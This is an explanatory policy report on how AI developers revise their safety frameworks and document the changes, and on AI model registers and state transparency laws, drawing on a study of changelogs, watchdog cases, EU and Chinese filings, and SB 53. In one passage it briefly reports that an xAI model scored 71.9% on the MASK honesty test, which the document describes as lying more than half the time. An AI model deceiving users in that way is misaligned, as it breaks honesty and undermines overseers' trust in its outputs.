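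On the lenient measure, the difference nearly disappears, at 33% for weakenings and 30% for strengthenings. Developers seem about equally likely to leave out either kind of change altogether, but they describe weakenings more vaguely. DeepMind, for example, had defined one danger level as AI progress speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. It dropped the number and the years in version 3.0, and its announcement described the definitions as "sharpened".

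Zhu considers two explanations. The people who write a changelog may record the changes they had in mind and miss the rest, in which case the omissions would not favour either direction. Or organisations may naturally describe what they add more fully than what they loosen, which fits the strict figures better. Neither explanation requires an intention to hide anything, and Zhu makes no claim about motive. The study has no comparison with other industries, so it does not show whether 64% is unusually high.

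### Watchtower

The Midas Project, a US non-profit that monitors AI companies, runs a public dashboard called Watchtower. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes it as a record of changes to companies' safety policies and violations of those policies. Zhu's study compares a policy only with its earlier version and does not cover violations.

Watchtower's staff compare a company's commitments with its actions, case by case, and sometimes ask the company to explain. In February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3, that scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro on a reasoning test. Google first told Watchtower that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing safety tests applied, and later said it had run additional tests. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the update, and Gallagher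 infers from this that customers had been using an unannounced model.

This method can produce a finding within days, and it reveals conduct that comparing documents would not. But the project chooses its cases and is campaigning for tougher rules. A list of notable failures can't show how common failures are or whether they tend in one direction, and Zhu notes that Watchtower publishes no measure of reliability.

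The two methods work well together in the case of xAI. Its framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. Zhu's tracing shows that in June 2026 xAI replaced the numerical limit with a general statement about acceptable risk, without publishing an account of the revision.

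Some of Watchtower's cases are disputes about how to interpret a text whose wording is not in question. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity. Watchtower objected that OpenAI's framework then required safeguards against misalignment, that is, against the model itself acting harmfully. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, and that its tests and internal experts had found no such ability.

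OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) mentions long-range autonomy in the column describing the risk, but the safeguards column has no such condition for large-scale internal use. That favours Watchtower's reading, although OpenAI has called the wording ambiguous. An archive can establish which wording was in force, but people still have to interpret what it required.

### The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's framework

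Both versions of OpenAI's framework are public, so readers can check what changed. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) promised to run tests for dangerous abilities on base models and "also on fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", with no safeguards in place. This was meant to measure the worst case, since extra training on biology, for example, could bring out abilities that an ordinary test misses.

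In the more flexible version 2, dated 15 April 2025, OpenAI commits to approximating what an attacker could extract by using the strongest settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses. The document says testers should adapt these measures to the access users will have, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released". The general promise to test fine-tuned versions thus became an example for open-weight models.

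Version 2 has a twelve-item change log in an appendix. In item 6, which covers methods for drawing out a model's abilities, OpenAI promises "more detail" and a willingness to "consider a range of techniques". The item leaves out that the promise to test fine-tuned versions had become conditional.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed the change within a day. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes him as writing that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He added that he was "overall happy" to see the framework updated and that the work wasn't strictly required. The texts confirm the omission, but his claim that the framework no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models slightly overstates the change. The rule still refers to such tests before a release of weights, and a decision to let customers fine-tune an existing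 model can require a new assessment.

By Zhu's definitions, this change is probably partially announced, because item 6 covers its general class. None of the twelve items covers another change, which Zhu codes as silent. The Beta version stated that OpenAI would "continue to enable external research and government access for model releases". Version 2 says OpenAI will work with outside testers if it decides that a model warrants deeper testing and if such testing is "available and feasible".

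Two other items describe real changes in a favourable light. In item 2, OpenAI removes the levels "low" and "medium" because they "were not operationally involved" in its work, but in the Beta version "medium" was the highest level of remaining risk at which OpenAI could deploy a model. In item 11, about a rival releasing a dangerous system, OpenAI promises to outline its approach for "maintaining responsible safeguards". The section itself allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements in that case, subject to conditions that include a public acknowledgement. Zhu counts this change as announced, but someone who read only item 11 might well not realise that the change allows weaker requirements.

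The change log begins with "Key changes include", so OpenAI never presented it as complete. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi nevertheless warned readers not to rely on it. The log openly lists other changes, including moving persuasion out of the framework (item 4) and giving safety drills a lower priority (item 10).

Goldman and Kahn quote no reply from OpenAI to Adler's point. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the revision as bringing a sharper focus and "stronger requirements" for reducing risks. In the framework itself, OpenAI explains that more frequent releases call for automated tests it can run quickly. That may be why it dropped the general promise, since making a specially trained copy of a model for each kind of misuse takes time, but OpenAI doesn't link the two.

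By 11 June OpenAI had replaced the April PDF with another under the same version number. Zhu compared it with the Internet Archive's copy of the original and found only changes in punctuation and the removal of a duplicated passage. Without the archived copy, outsiders could not have confirmed that the replacement was harmless. A transcription would not always be an adequate substitute for an archived copy. AGORA, a database of AI policies, refers readers of its entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* to the official source for the authoritative text. In version 2, one of the weakenings that Zhu coded as silent is in a footnote, which a careless transcription could easily omit.

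### Comparing developers' changelogs

Developers account for their revisions in very different ways. In the table, partially announced changes count toward the strict rate but not the lenient one.

| Revision | Developer's account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | List of changes | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose announcement | 86 | 67% | 31% |
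| Anthropic 3.0 to 3.1 | Marked-up comparison | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | List of changes | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose announcement | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | List of changes | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | List of changes | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | List of changes | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Prose announcement | 24 | 71% | 25% |
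| xAI, four revisions | None | 88 | not defined | not defined |

Long explanations don't seem to help. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 had 14,274 words and left two-thirds of the changes at least partly unidentified, while DeepMind's account of version 3.1 had 358 words and the lowest strict rate of any prose or list. Zhu argues that the number of separate items matters more, and finds that the strict rate falls as that number rises (rank correlation −0.58). With only eight pairs, a correlation of that size could easily be chance. Microsoft and OpenAI both had one item for every 3.5 changes, yet their strict rates were 86% and 57%, so the content of the items probably matters as much as their number.

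Anthropic has the best record, but also one of the most mixed. It published marked-up comparisons (redlines) for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. It was open about that version's main change, the end of its promise to pause training if it couldn't keep a model safe. *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026) reported the change the next day, based on the company's blog post. Zhu found changes that Anthropic's account left out, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

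Some commitments also move between documents. Anthropic moved its security audits to a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, written for legal purposes, without connecting the two in its account. That document has a changelog covering four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from its website, so readers can't check the company's description of the changes. OpenAI's legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, overlaps with its Preparedness Framework. Anyone tracking a company's promises now has to follow both kinds of document.

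### Cheap fixes

The simplest improvement is to give each version a permanent address, with a separate address that always leads to the newest one. Developers would issue a new version for every correction, even a misspelled name, and keep the old file online. Storing a few dozen PDFs costs almost nothing.

Software can produce a dated redline in seconds, and Anthropic's record shows that a large developer can publish one routinely. The redline from version 3.0 to 3.1 showed all five material changes, two of which were missing from Anthropic's written summaries or described only vaguely. But a redline marks every edit, so for a complete rewrite it would mark nearly the whole text. Zhu therefore proposes that developers also list each material change and its direction. California's law requires less, since a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification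 within 30 days, but the justification need not include such a list.

A published hash for each version would let anyone confirm that they have the same file as everyone else. OpenAI's April and June files are both labelled version 2, but their hashes begin 432de80 and fae6e4c respectively. The hash would have changed for all nine files that developers replaced, including the eight with no material difference, so a new hash is most useful as a prompt to compare the texts. ConductAtlas already does something similar for OpenAI's privacy policy, giving each saved version a date, a short hash and a note on whether the change was material. Outsiders should save the hashes as developers publish them, because a company could replace a PDF and its hash together.

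## Government registers of AI models and systems

A developer that gave every version a permanent address and a published hash would still control the record. With a government register, a public body keeps the record instead. The developer fills in a form, and the law sets the questions, the deadline and the penalty for leaving something out.

A register can also expose omissions. The law behind it defines which models or tests belong on it, so a missing entry is a breach. A timestamp authority only dates what it receives and can't tell what a developer didn't send. Even with a register, someone has to learn about a missing model some other way, and the form has to require the facts that matter.

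### The precedent of clinical trials

Medicine has the longest experience of registering tests before anyone knows the results. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) showed why this matters. Companies seeking approval for a drug have to tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about their trials, so the agency's files served as an accidental register. The files held 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, and the FDA considered 38 of the trials positive. Journals had published 37 of those 38. Of the other 36, they had left 22 unpublished and had published 11 in a form that made the result look positive. As a result, 94% of the trials in journals appeared to have succeeded, while the FDA considered only 51% of all the trials positive.

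The US register ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. In 2004, a group of leading medical journals announced that they would consider a trial for publication only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. A 2007 US law then made registration compulsory for most drug and device trials beyond the earliest stage. It also required sponsors to report results within a year of the trial's completion, with fines of up to $10,000 a day for those who remain in violation.

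An entry names the trial's primary outcome, the measure that will decide whether the treatment worked. If a heart drug lowers blood pressure but doesn't prevent heart attacks, the researchers can't present blood pressure as the original goal without contradicting their entry.

Compliance with clinical trial registration has been poor. *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu et al., 2009) checked 323 published trials and found that researchers had registered only 147 (46%) before the trial ended and with a clear primary outcome. In 46 of those 147, the published primary outcome differed from the registered one, which readers could detect only because the register entries were public. The effect of the change was clear in 23 of the 46, and in 19 of those it favoured a statistically significant result.

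The legal duty to report clinical trial results has not worked much better. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that sponsors had reported results on time for 41% of 4,209 trials, and on time or late for 64%. At that point the government had never fined a sponsor for failing to report.

Registration may still have changed clinical trial results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, studied large heart-disease trials funded by one US institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit on their primary outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register their trials, two of 25 did. The trials also changed in other ways over those years, so registration is probably only part of the explanation.

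### Registering safety tests in advance

Proposals for advance registration in AI have mostly concerned academic experiments. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) lists questions for language researchers to answer before a study. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman and colleagues, 2023) does the same for predictive models, partly to stop researchers from reusing test data or making choices after seeing the results.

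A register entry for a safety test could identify the model, safeguards, test and settings in the same way as a signed test result, and also state the pass mark and the planned number of attempts. Readers could then see whether the developer had planned one attempt or ten, which would address the problem of developers repeating a test until the model passes.

Practice runs are easier to hide in AI testing than in medicine, so clinical trial registration is a weaker precedent on this point. Many people know that a clinical trial took place because it involves hospitals, patients and ethics committees, but a developer can run an automated test on its own computers and see the score before registering it. The register could issue a random seed with each entry to prove that the official run came afterwards, but the developer could still learn roughly what to expect from a practice run with another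 seed. Advance registration therefore works best when an outside tester holds the questions.

Fixing the method in advance could also make some safety tests worse. Testers who look for dangerous abilities learn as they go which prompts and tools reveal them. If a plan stopped testers from using what they learned, they would underestimate the model's abilities. ClinicalTrials.gov handles changes to a plan by keeping dated versions of each entry. A register of safety tests could do the same and label exploratory work.

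### The EU database of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of AI systems and a separate notification procedure for the most capable models. A system is a product with a purpose, such as software that ranks job applicants, while a model is the trained program inside it.

The database covers AI systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including hiring, credit scoring and policing. *Article 49*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires providers to register themselves and the system before it goes on sale or into use. Public authorities must also register their use of such a system, but private companies need not. Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as the water supply, go into national registers instead.

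Most entries are open to anyone, and under the European Commission's *Article 71* they should be machine-readable. Only the Commission and certain national authorities can see entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. Companies have to prove their identity before they can register, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the database, so an entry is decent evidence of who is responsible for a system.

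An entry in the EU database of high-risk AI systems is weak evidence of dates and versions. *Annex VIII* of the EU AI Act lists 13 fields for a high-risk system, such as its trade name, purpose, inputs, status and the EU countries where it is available. None is specifically for a release date, a version number or a hash. The provider must give "any additional unambiguous reference" that helps to identify the system, and could include a hash there. The main dates are in the attachments, such as the declaration of conformity, in which the provider states that the system meets the Act's requirements.

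Providers must keep their entries up to date, but Article 71 doesn't require the database to show earlier versions or the date of an entry. Anyone who wants to know what an entry contained on an earlier date may have to look for a copy in a web archive.

### Systems that providers consider exempt

A provider must still register a system on the Annex III list if it concludes that the system is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Outsiders can then see who is claiming the exemption, and they may well disagree with the claim.

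The Commission wanted to drop this duty in the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments to the Act. Negotiators put it back, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reported. But the adopted text, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), removes the form's fields for a short summary of the provider's reasons and for the countries where the system is available. Readers will still learn which of the Act's conditions a provider relies on, but not why the provider thinks its system meets that condition. National authorities can ask for the full assessment.

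The edited text still lists the field for countries in the closed section of the database, although that field no longer exists.

### When the EU's registration duty starts

The EU adopted the Omnibus on 8 July 2026. It was published on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, and took effect three days later. It delayed the main duties for high-risk systems:

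| Type of system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety parts of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

Only Annex III systems go into the database, so the relevant date is December 2027. On paper, though, the registration duty has applied since 2 August 2026, because it is in Section 5 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems and the Omnibus postpones only Sections 1 to 3. The rules that define a high-risk system are in Section 1. Until those apply, no system legally counts as high-risk, so providers probably have nothing they must register, although the adopted text doesn't say so explicitly.

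The European Commission already has a website for the database, titled *High-Risk AI Systems Database*. The Commission describes it as "the official database" in the welcome text, under a heading that reads "POC", a common abbreviation for "proof of concept".

Systems that reach the EU market before the deadline are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly. A provider that places just one unit on the market in time can keep selling identical units afterwards. For example, a company can skip registration if it first sells its hiring software on 1 December 2027, but not if it starts two days later.

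The EU database won't help settle a dispute about that date, because systems exempt from the duties don't have to be registered in it. The provider will need contracts, invoices or an independent timestamp on a copy of the software. It may also have to show that the design hasn't changed since, and a hash of the original files would be useful evidence.

### Notifying the EU of the most capable models

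General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, don't go into the database themselves. Instead, the two-week notification duty applies to them, starting at 10^25 training operations. Above that threshold, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning risk that could affect the whole EU market. The notification must include information showing that the model meets the condition, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*.

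The two-week deadline for notifying the Commission can pass before the model is finished. According to the Act's preamble (in a copy posted online by the consultancy DATUREX), providers allocate computing capacity in advance and so can know early that a model will pass the threshold. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* advises companies to estimate the total computation before starting a large training run and to notify the Commission if it exceeds the threshold. A notification made in March is therefore evidence that the company planned such a model by then. It doesn't show that the model already existed, and the released model may differ from the plan.

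A provider can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate unreported models, or models below the threshold, as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The provider then has to wait at least six months before asking for a review.

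Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it current, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but sets no deadline for publication. As far as public sources show, the Commission had not published the list by early December 2026, 16 months after the notification duty began. Even a list of only names and dates would help outsiders, who could compare it with the models that companies have announced and ask about any that were missing.

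AIAL looked for the public summaries of training data that providers must publish under the Act. It found 39 and concluded in August 2026 that 20 models had none. Nobody outside the Commission can do the same count for notifications.

The Commission has been able to investigate missing notifications since 2 August 2026, when its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned model safety and security, and the Commission didn't publicly identify who received those. More than 30 companies received requests about missing training summaries. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that failings in safety measures can lead to fines of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover,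 whichever is higher.

### China's filings

China's filing system is older and publishes more dates. Since March 2022, companies whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to file their recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the videos in a feed, with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. A company has ten working days from launch to submit details of the algorithm, a security self-assessment and a description for the public. The CAC published its first list, of 30 algorithms, in August 2022. New rules in 2023 extended filing to synthetic media and generative AI, including chatbots.

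Chatbots and similar services for the Chinese public go through a stricter procedure, first with the provincial office and then with the CAC. In practice, companies complete this procedure before a general launch, so it works more like a licence than a register. A technical standard from February 2024 describes the tests a company should run beforehand. At least 90% of the answers in a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer.

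The standard's first category of unacceptable content is material that violates "core socialist values". A filing is therefore poor evidence on the safety questions that a system card covers, such as whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

The CAC's lists give the model's name, the company, the province and the filing date, but not the test results or the self-assessment. Services must display the name and filing number of the model they use, so customers can look up the entry. The first list of generative AI services, in 2024, had 117 entries. The total was 302 at the end of that year, 346 by the end of March 2025 and more than 600 by November. Applications built on a model that another company has filed need only a simpler registration with the provincial office, and the CAC counts them separately.

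These dates come from an outside body, which most release dates don't, but they aren't release dates. A company may launch weeks after the filing, and the generative AI rules don't apply to models that it uses only internally or offers only abroad. Weights that anyone can download may circulate long before a public service built on them appears in the list. The lists have no version numbers or hashes, so a reader can't tell whether a company has replaced the model behind a name since it filed.

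### Proposals for a national register of large models

In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the publisher Tim O'Reilly made the best-known proposal for a register of the models themselves. They argued that governments knew only what companies chose to tell them. Under their plan, developers would give the government a confidential description of each large model's size, training methods, training data and known abilities, but would keep the weights and the data.

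The plan relies on customers for enforcement. Using an unregistered model would be illegal, so a bank or hospital would ask the developer for proof of registration before signing a contract. Medical journals used similar leverage when they made trial registration a condition of publication. This approach works as long as the customers or journals check, and many of the journals in the study by Mathieu and colleagues evidently did not.

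*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which Hadfield co-authored, develops the idea into a detailed design. Developers would register a model before public deployment and confirm or correct the entry twice a year. The entry would include the computing power used in training, the type and origin of the data, any test results, the security measures and how the developer monitors the model after deployment. The government would run the register itself and could fine developers a percentage of annual turnover.

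The researchers point to existing registers for dangerous goods. EU law, for instance, requires companies to register any chemical they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. Under the US register for dangerous germs and toxins, officials inspect the laboratories and check the backgrounds of key staff. The model register, by contrast, would consist mainly of what developers report about themselves, so a false entry might stay in it for a long time.

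No country has adopted this design. The closest the US came was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's transparency reports, covered in the next section, are company publications rather than register entries.

### Objections to a national register

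One objection to registration is that companies would have to hand over details their competitors want. Hadfield and colleagues answer that only the government would see them, under a duty of confidentiality, whereas the then-draft EU law would have put such details in a public database. Confidentiality protects the companies, but it removes much of the register's value as a record. A journalist who doubts a release date or a test result can't check it against a confidential entry, and such checks can expose problems. The published antidepressant trials, for example, looked sound until someone compared them with the FDA's files.

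A register could solve most of this by splitting each entry into a public part and a confidential part. The public part would need only the developer, the model's name, the date of entry and a hash of the confidential part, with a random value added before hashing so that outsiders couldn't confirm guesses about the contents. If a dispute arose, the developer or a court could reveal the full entry, and anyone could check it against the hash.

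A single collection of technical details about every leading model would be an obvious target for spies. Hadfield and colleagues want a "highly secure" register, and leaving out the weights limits the damage from a break-in. The later design is riskier because it would require developers to describe the security protecting each model's key components, which would be more useful to a thief than the number of parameters. The government could instead ask which recognised security standard a developer meets, and inspect the details on site.

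The proposals require little information that a developer wouldn't already have, and neither requires a model to pass a test to be registered. McKernon and colleagues would also let developers group models into families and keep full information only for the most capable ones. This saves work but would make it harder to establish which model a claim concerns. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, could easily end up in one family entry. Listing every released version with its date and hash would take a developer a few minutes per release, and the longer answers could still cover the whole family.

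**Thresholds.** A register needs a rule for which models to include, and any fixed rule becomes outdated. In 2023 Hadfield and colleagues suggested a threshold slightly above the abilities of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Models that run on a single computer have since outscored GPT-4 on many tests, so that threshold would now cover many small developers. A threshold based on training compute is easier to check but misses models that reach the same abilities with less. It can also be ambiguous, since a developer may train a model in stages or build it from an earlier one.

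The EU's combined approach is reasonable. Providers must notify the Commission when a model reaches a compute threshold, but they can argue that the model should be an exception, and the Commission can add models that fall below the threshold. The threshold may change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that lists a review of it among the Commission's priorities for 2026.

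The developers most likely to cause harm are also the least likely to register. Hadfield and colleagues accept that most developers who comply will mean no harm, and argue that this is useful because it lets investigators concentrate on the rest. But investigators would still have to find the unregistered developers, and if a developer never sells its model, there are no customers to report it. McKernon and colleagues would require registration only before public deployment, which leaves out internal use. A registration duty that starts with training, as in the EU, would cover a model earlier, and the register entry would predate the developer's later claims about it.

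## Legal and voluntary deadlines for publishing safety documents

No US law set deadlines for AI developers to publish safety information about their models until California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Before then, developers had made promises in their safety frameworks and to governments, mostly without dates. Developers publish most of the documents SB 53 requires on their own websites and send a few others to the state in confidence.

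### Late system cards before the law

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google said the March release was experimental and that the card would follow once the model was generally available. But paying subscribers could use the model from the first day, and Google opened it to free users within a week. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of breaking the safety commitments it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was meeting those commitments.

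Other developers also published late or not at all. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published its model card about six weeks later. The voluntary commitments let each company decide whether a release was "experimental" or a model was at the "frontier", so outsiders who complained about a delay had no deadline to cite.

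### The deadlines in SB 53

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier models", meaning broadly trained, general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer has trained such a model or begun to. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

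| Document | Who must produce it | Deadline | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | Before or at deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model | The public |
| Safety framework | Large developers | Review at least once a year | The public |
| Changed framework, with a justification | Large developers | Within 30 days of a material change | The public |
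| Summary of risk assessments for internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | The state's emergency services office |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery | The same office |
| Report of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |

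A transparency report must include the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside testers, and the other steps they took under their framework. A system card that contains all this counts as a transparency report.

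The law doesn't set a minimum level of detail for the summaries. In its bill analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as taking "a very light-touch approach". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, uses its title to describe the approach because companies design their own safety practices and the state checks their claims. The report lists how detailed the frameworks should be among the unsettled questions.

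The law requires the report to state the model's release date but not the report's own publication date. A developer that published the report two days late could therefore state the correct release date and appear to have complied. To check whether a developer met the deadline, a reader needs evidence that the report was online by deployment, such as an archive capture or an outside timestamp. The law also does not require developers to keep earlier versions of a report online.

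Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The statute doesn't require them to publish a hash of the full version. If the state asked for the full version four years later, officials would have to trust that the stored file was the original. Publishing a hash of the full version, computed with a random value added, alongside the redacted report would let officials check this and would take almost no effort.

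The act sets penalties only for large developers, which can be fined up to $1 million per violation for missing or incomplete documents, unreported incidents, materially false statements about catastrophic risk, or breaking their own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue. For a company with revenue above $500 million, the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, but the act sets no fine if they don't.

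### What counts as deployment

The deadline for a transparency report depends on the meaning of "deploy", which the statute defines as making a frontier model available to any third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".

Under this definition, it doesn't matter whether a developer calls a release a preview, an experiment or a research programme. If the law had been in force in March 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had been above the compute threshold, Google would have had to publish its report on 25 March. Limited access also counts as deployment, even if the developer gives the model to only one business customer. Internal deployment and pre-launch access for outside testers do not count.

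The deadline is hard to determine when a partner both uses a model and reports back on it. For example, a bank that gets early access to look for flaws in its own software is using the model, but the developer may say it mainly wanted the bank's feedback. The deadline depends on the arrangement's primary purpose, and outsiders rarely see the contract.

A "substantially modified version" of a model also needs a new report, but the statute doesn't define that phrase. Instead, each large developer must describe in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. The developer therefore sets its own test for when it must publish a new report, although the attorney general can sue if it doesn't follow that test. The phrase may not cover changes to the safeguards around a model, since the act defines a model by how it was trained and how it produces outputs. For example, Anthropic's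 change to one of Fable 5's safeguards two days after launch might not have required a new report.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks and transparency reports it requires as identical to California's. The main difference in timing is that developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules, so New York could define vague terms without passing a new law. As in California, only the attorney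 general can enforce the act, and private citizens have no right to sue, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk.

Illinois followed in July with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). Law firms disagree about when the governor signed it. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) and Wilson Sonsini (2026) give 6 July, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 7 July. The discrepancy has no legal effect because the law starts on a fixed date, 1 January 2027.

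Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* lists the contents of Illinois's transparency reports, including the release date, in nearly the same words as California's. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the duty to have a safety framework does not begin until 1 January 2028, when Illinois will also start requiring independent audits, which neither California nor New York requires. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

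Companies that sell the same models in all three states will probably follow the shortest deadline in each of them. From January 2027, a developer that must report an incident to New York within three days will have little reason to take the full 15 days California allows.

### Models below the compute threshold

All the duties to publish depend on the threshold of 10^26 operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) that many used far fewer.

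SB 53 therefore didn't require transparency reports for those models. Anthropic published system cards for its major releases anyway, but the cards for models below the threshold were voluntary, so publishing them late or with little detail would not have broken this part of the law. Anthropic presumably remains a frontier developer, because "most" implies that at least one model is above the threshold. Outsiders can seldom tell which models are covered, since companies usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so the developer of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission but doesn't have to publish a report under SB 53.

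The statute counts the operations used in the first training run and in "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, takes up a growing share of training. If a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 9 × 10^25, and it can release the model without a report. If it uses another 2 × 10^25 on an update six months later, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26. The updated version is then a frontier model and needs a report at or before its release, even if it is only slightly better than the old one.

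The compute threshold seems to apply to each model separately. A developer could train a base model with 7 × 10^25 operations, then use another 2 × 10^25 to build each of two products from it. The total would be 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but each product would count as 9 × 10^25, below the threshold.

The law probably doesn't cover a small company that fine-tunes someone else's model. The original training run counts toward the model's total computing power, but the company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, the threshold amount.

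Some kinds of computing may not count. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* says that developers now rely heavily on distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs, and on training data generated by other models. Compute-based rules often leave out the computing these methods use, and SB 53 mentions neither method. A developer could train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, use it only internally, and sell a distilled version that took 3 × 10^25. On a plain reading, it would not have to publish a transparency report for either model, because it never deployed the first and the second is too small. It would still need a framework that covers the large model's internal use, and would have to send the state summaries of the risks.

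Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that since June 2026 the company has recommended a training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He said Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because he believes it trains its models more efficiently.

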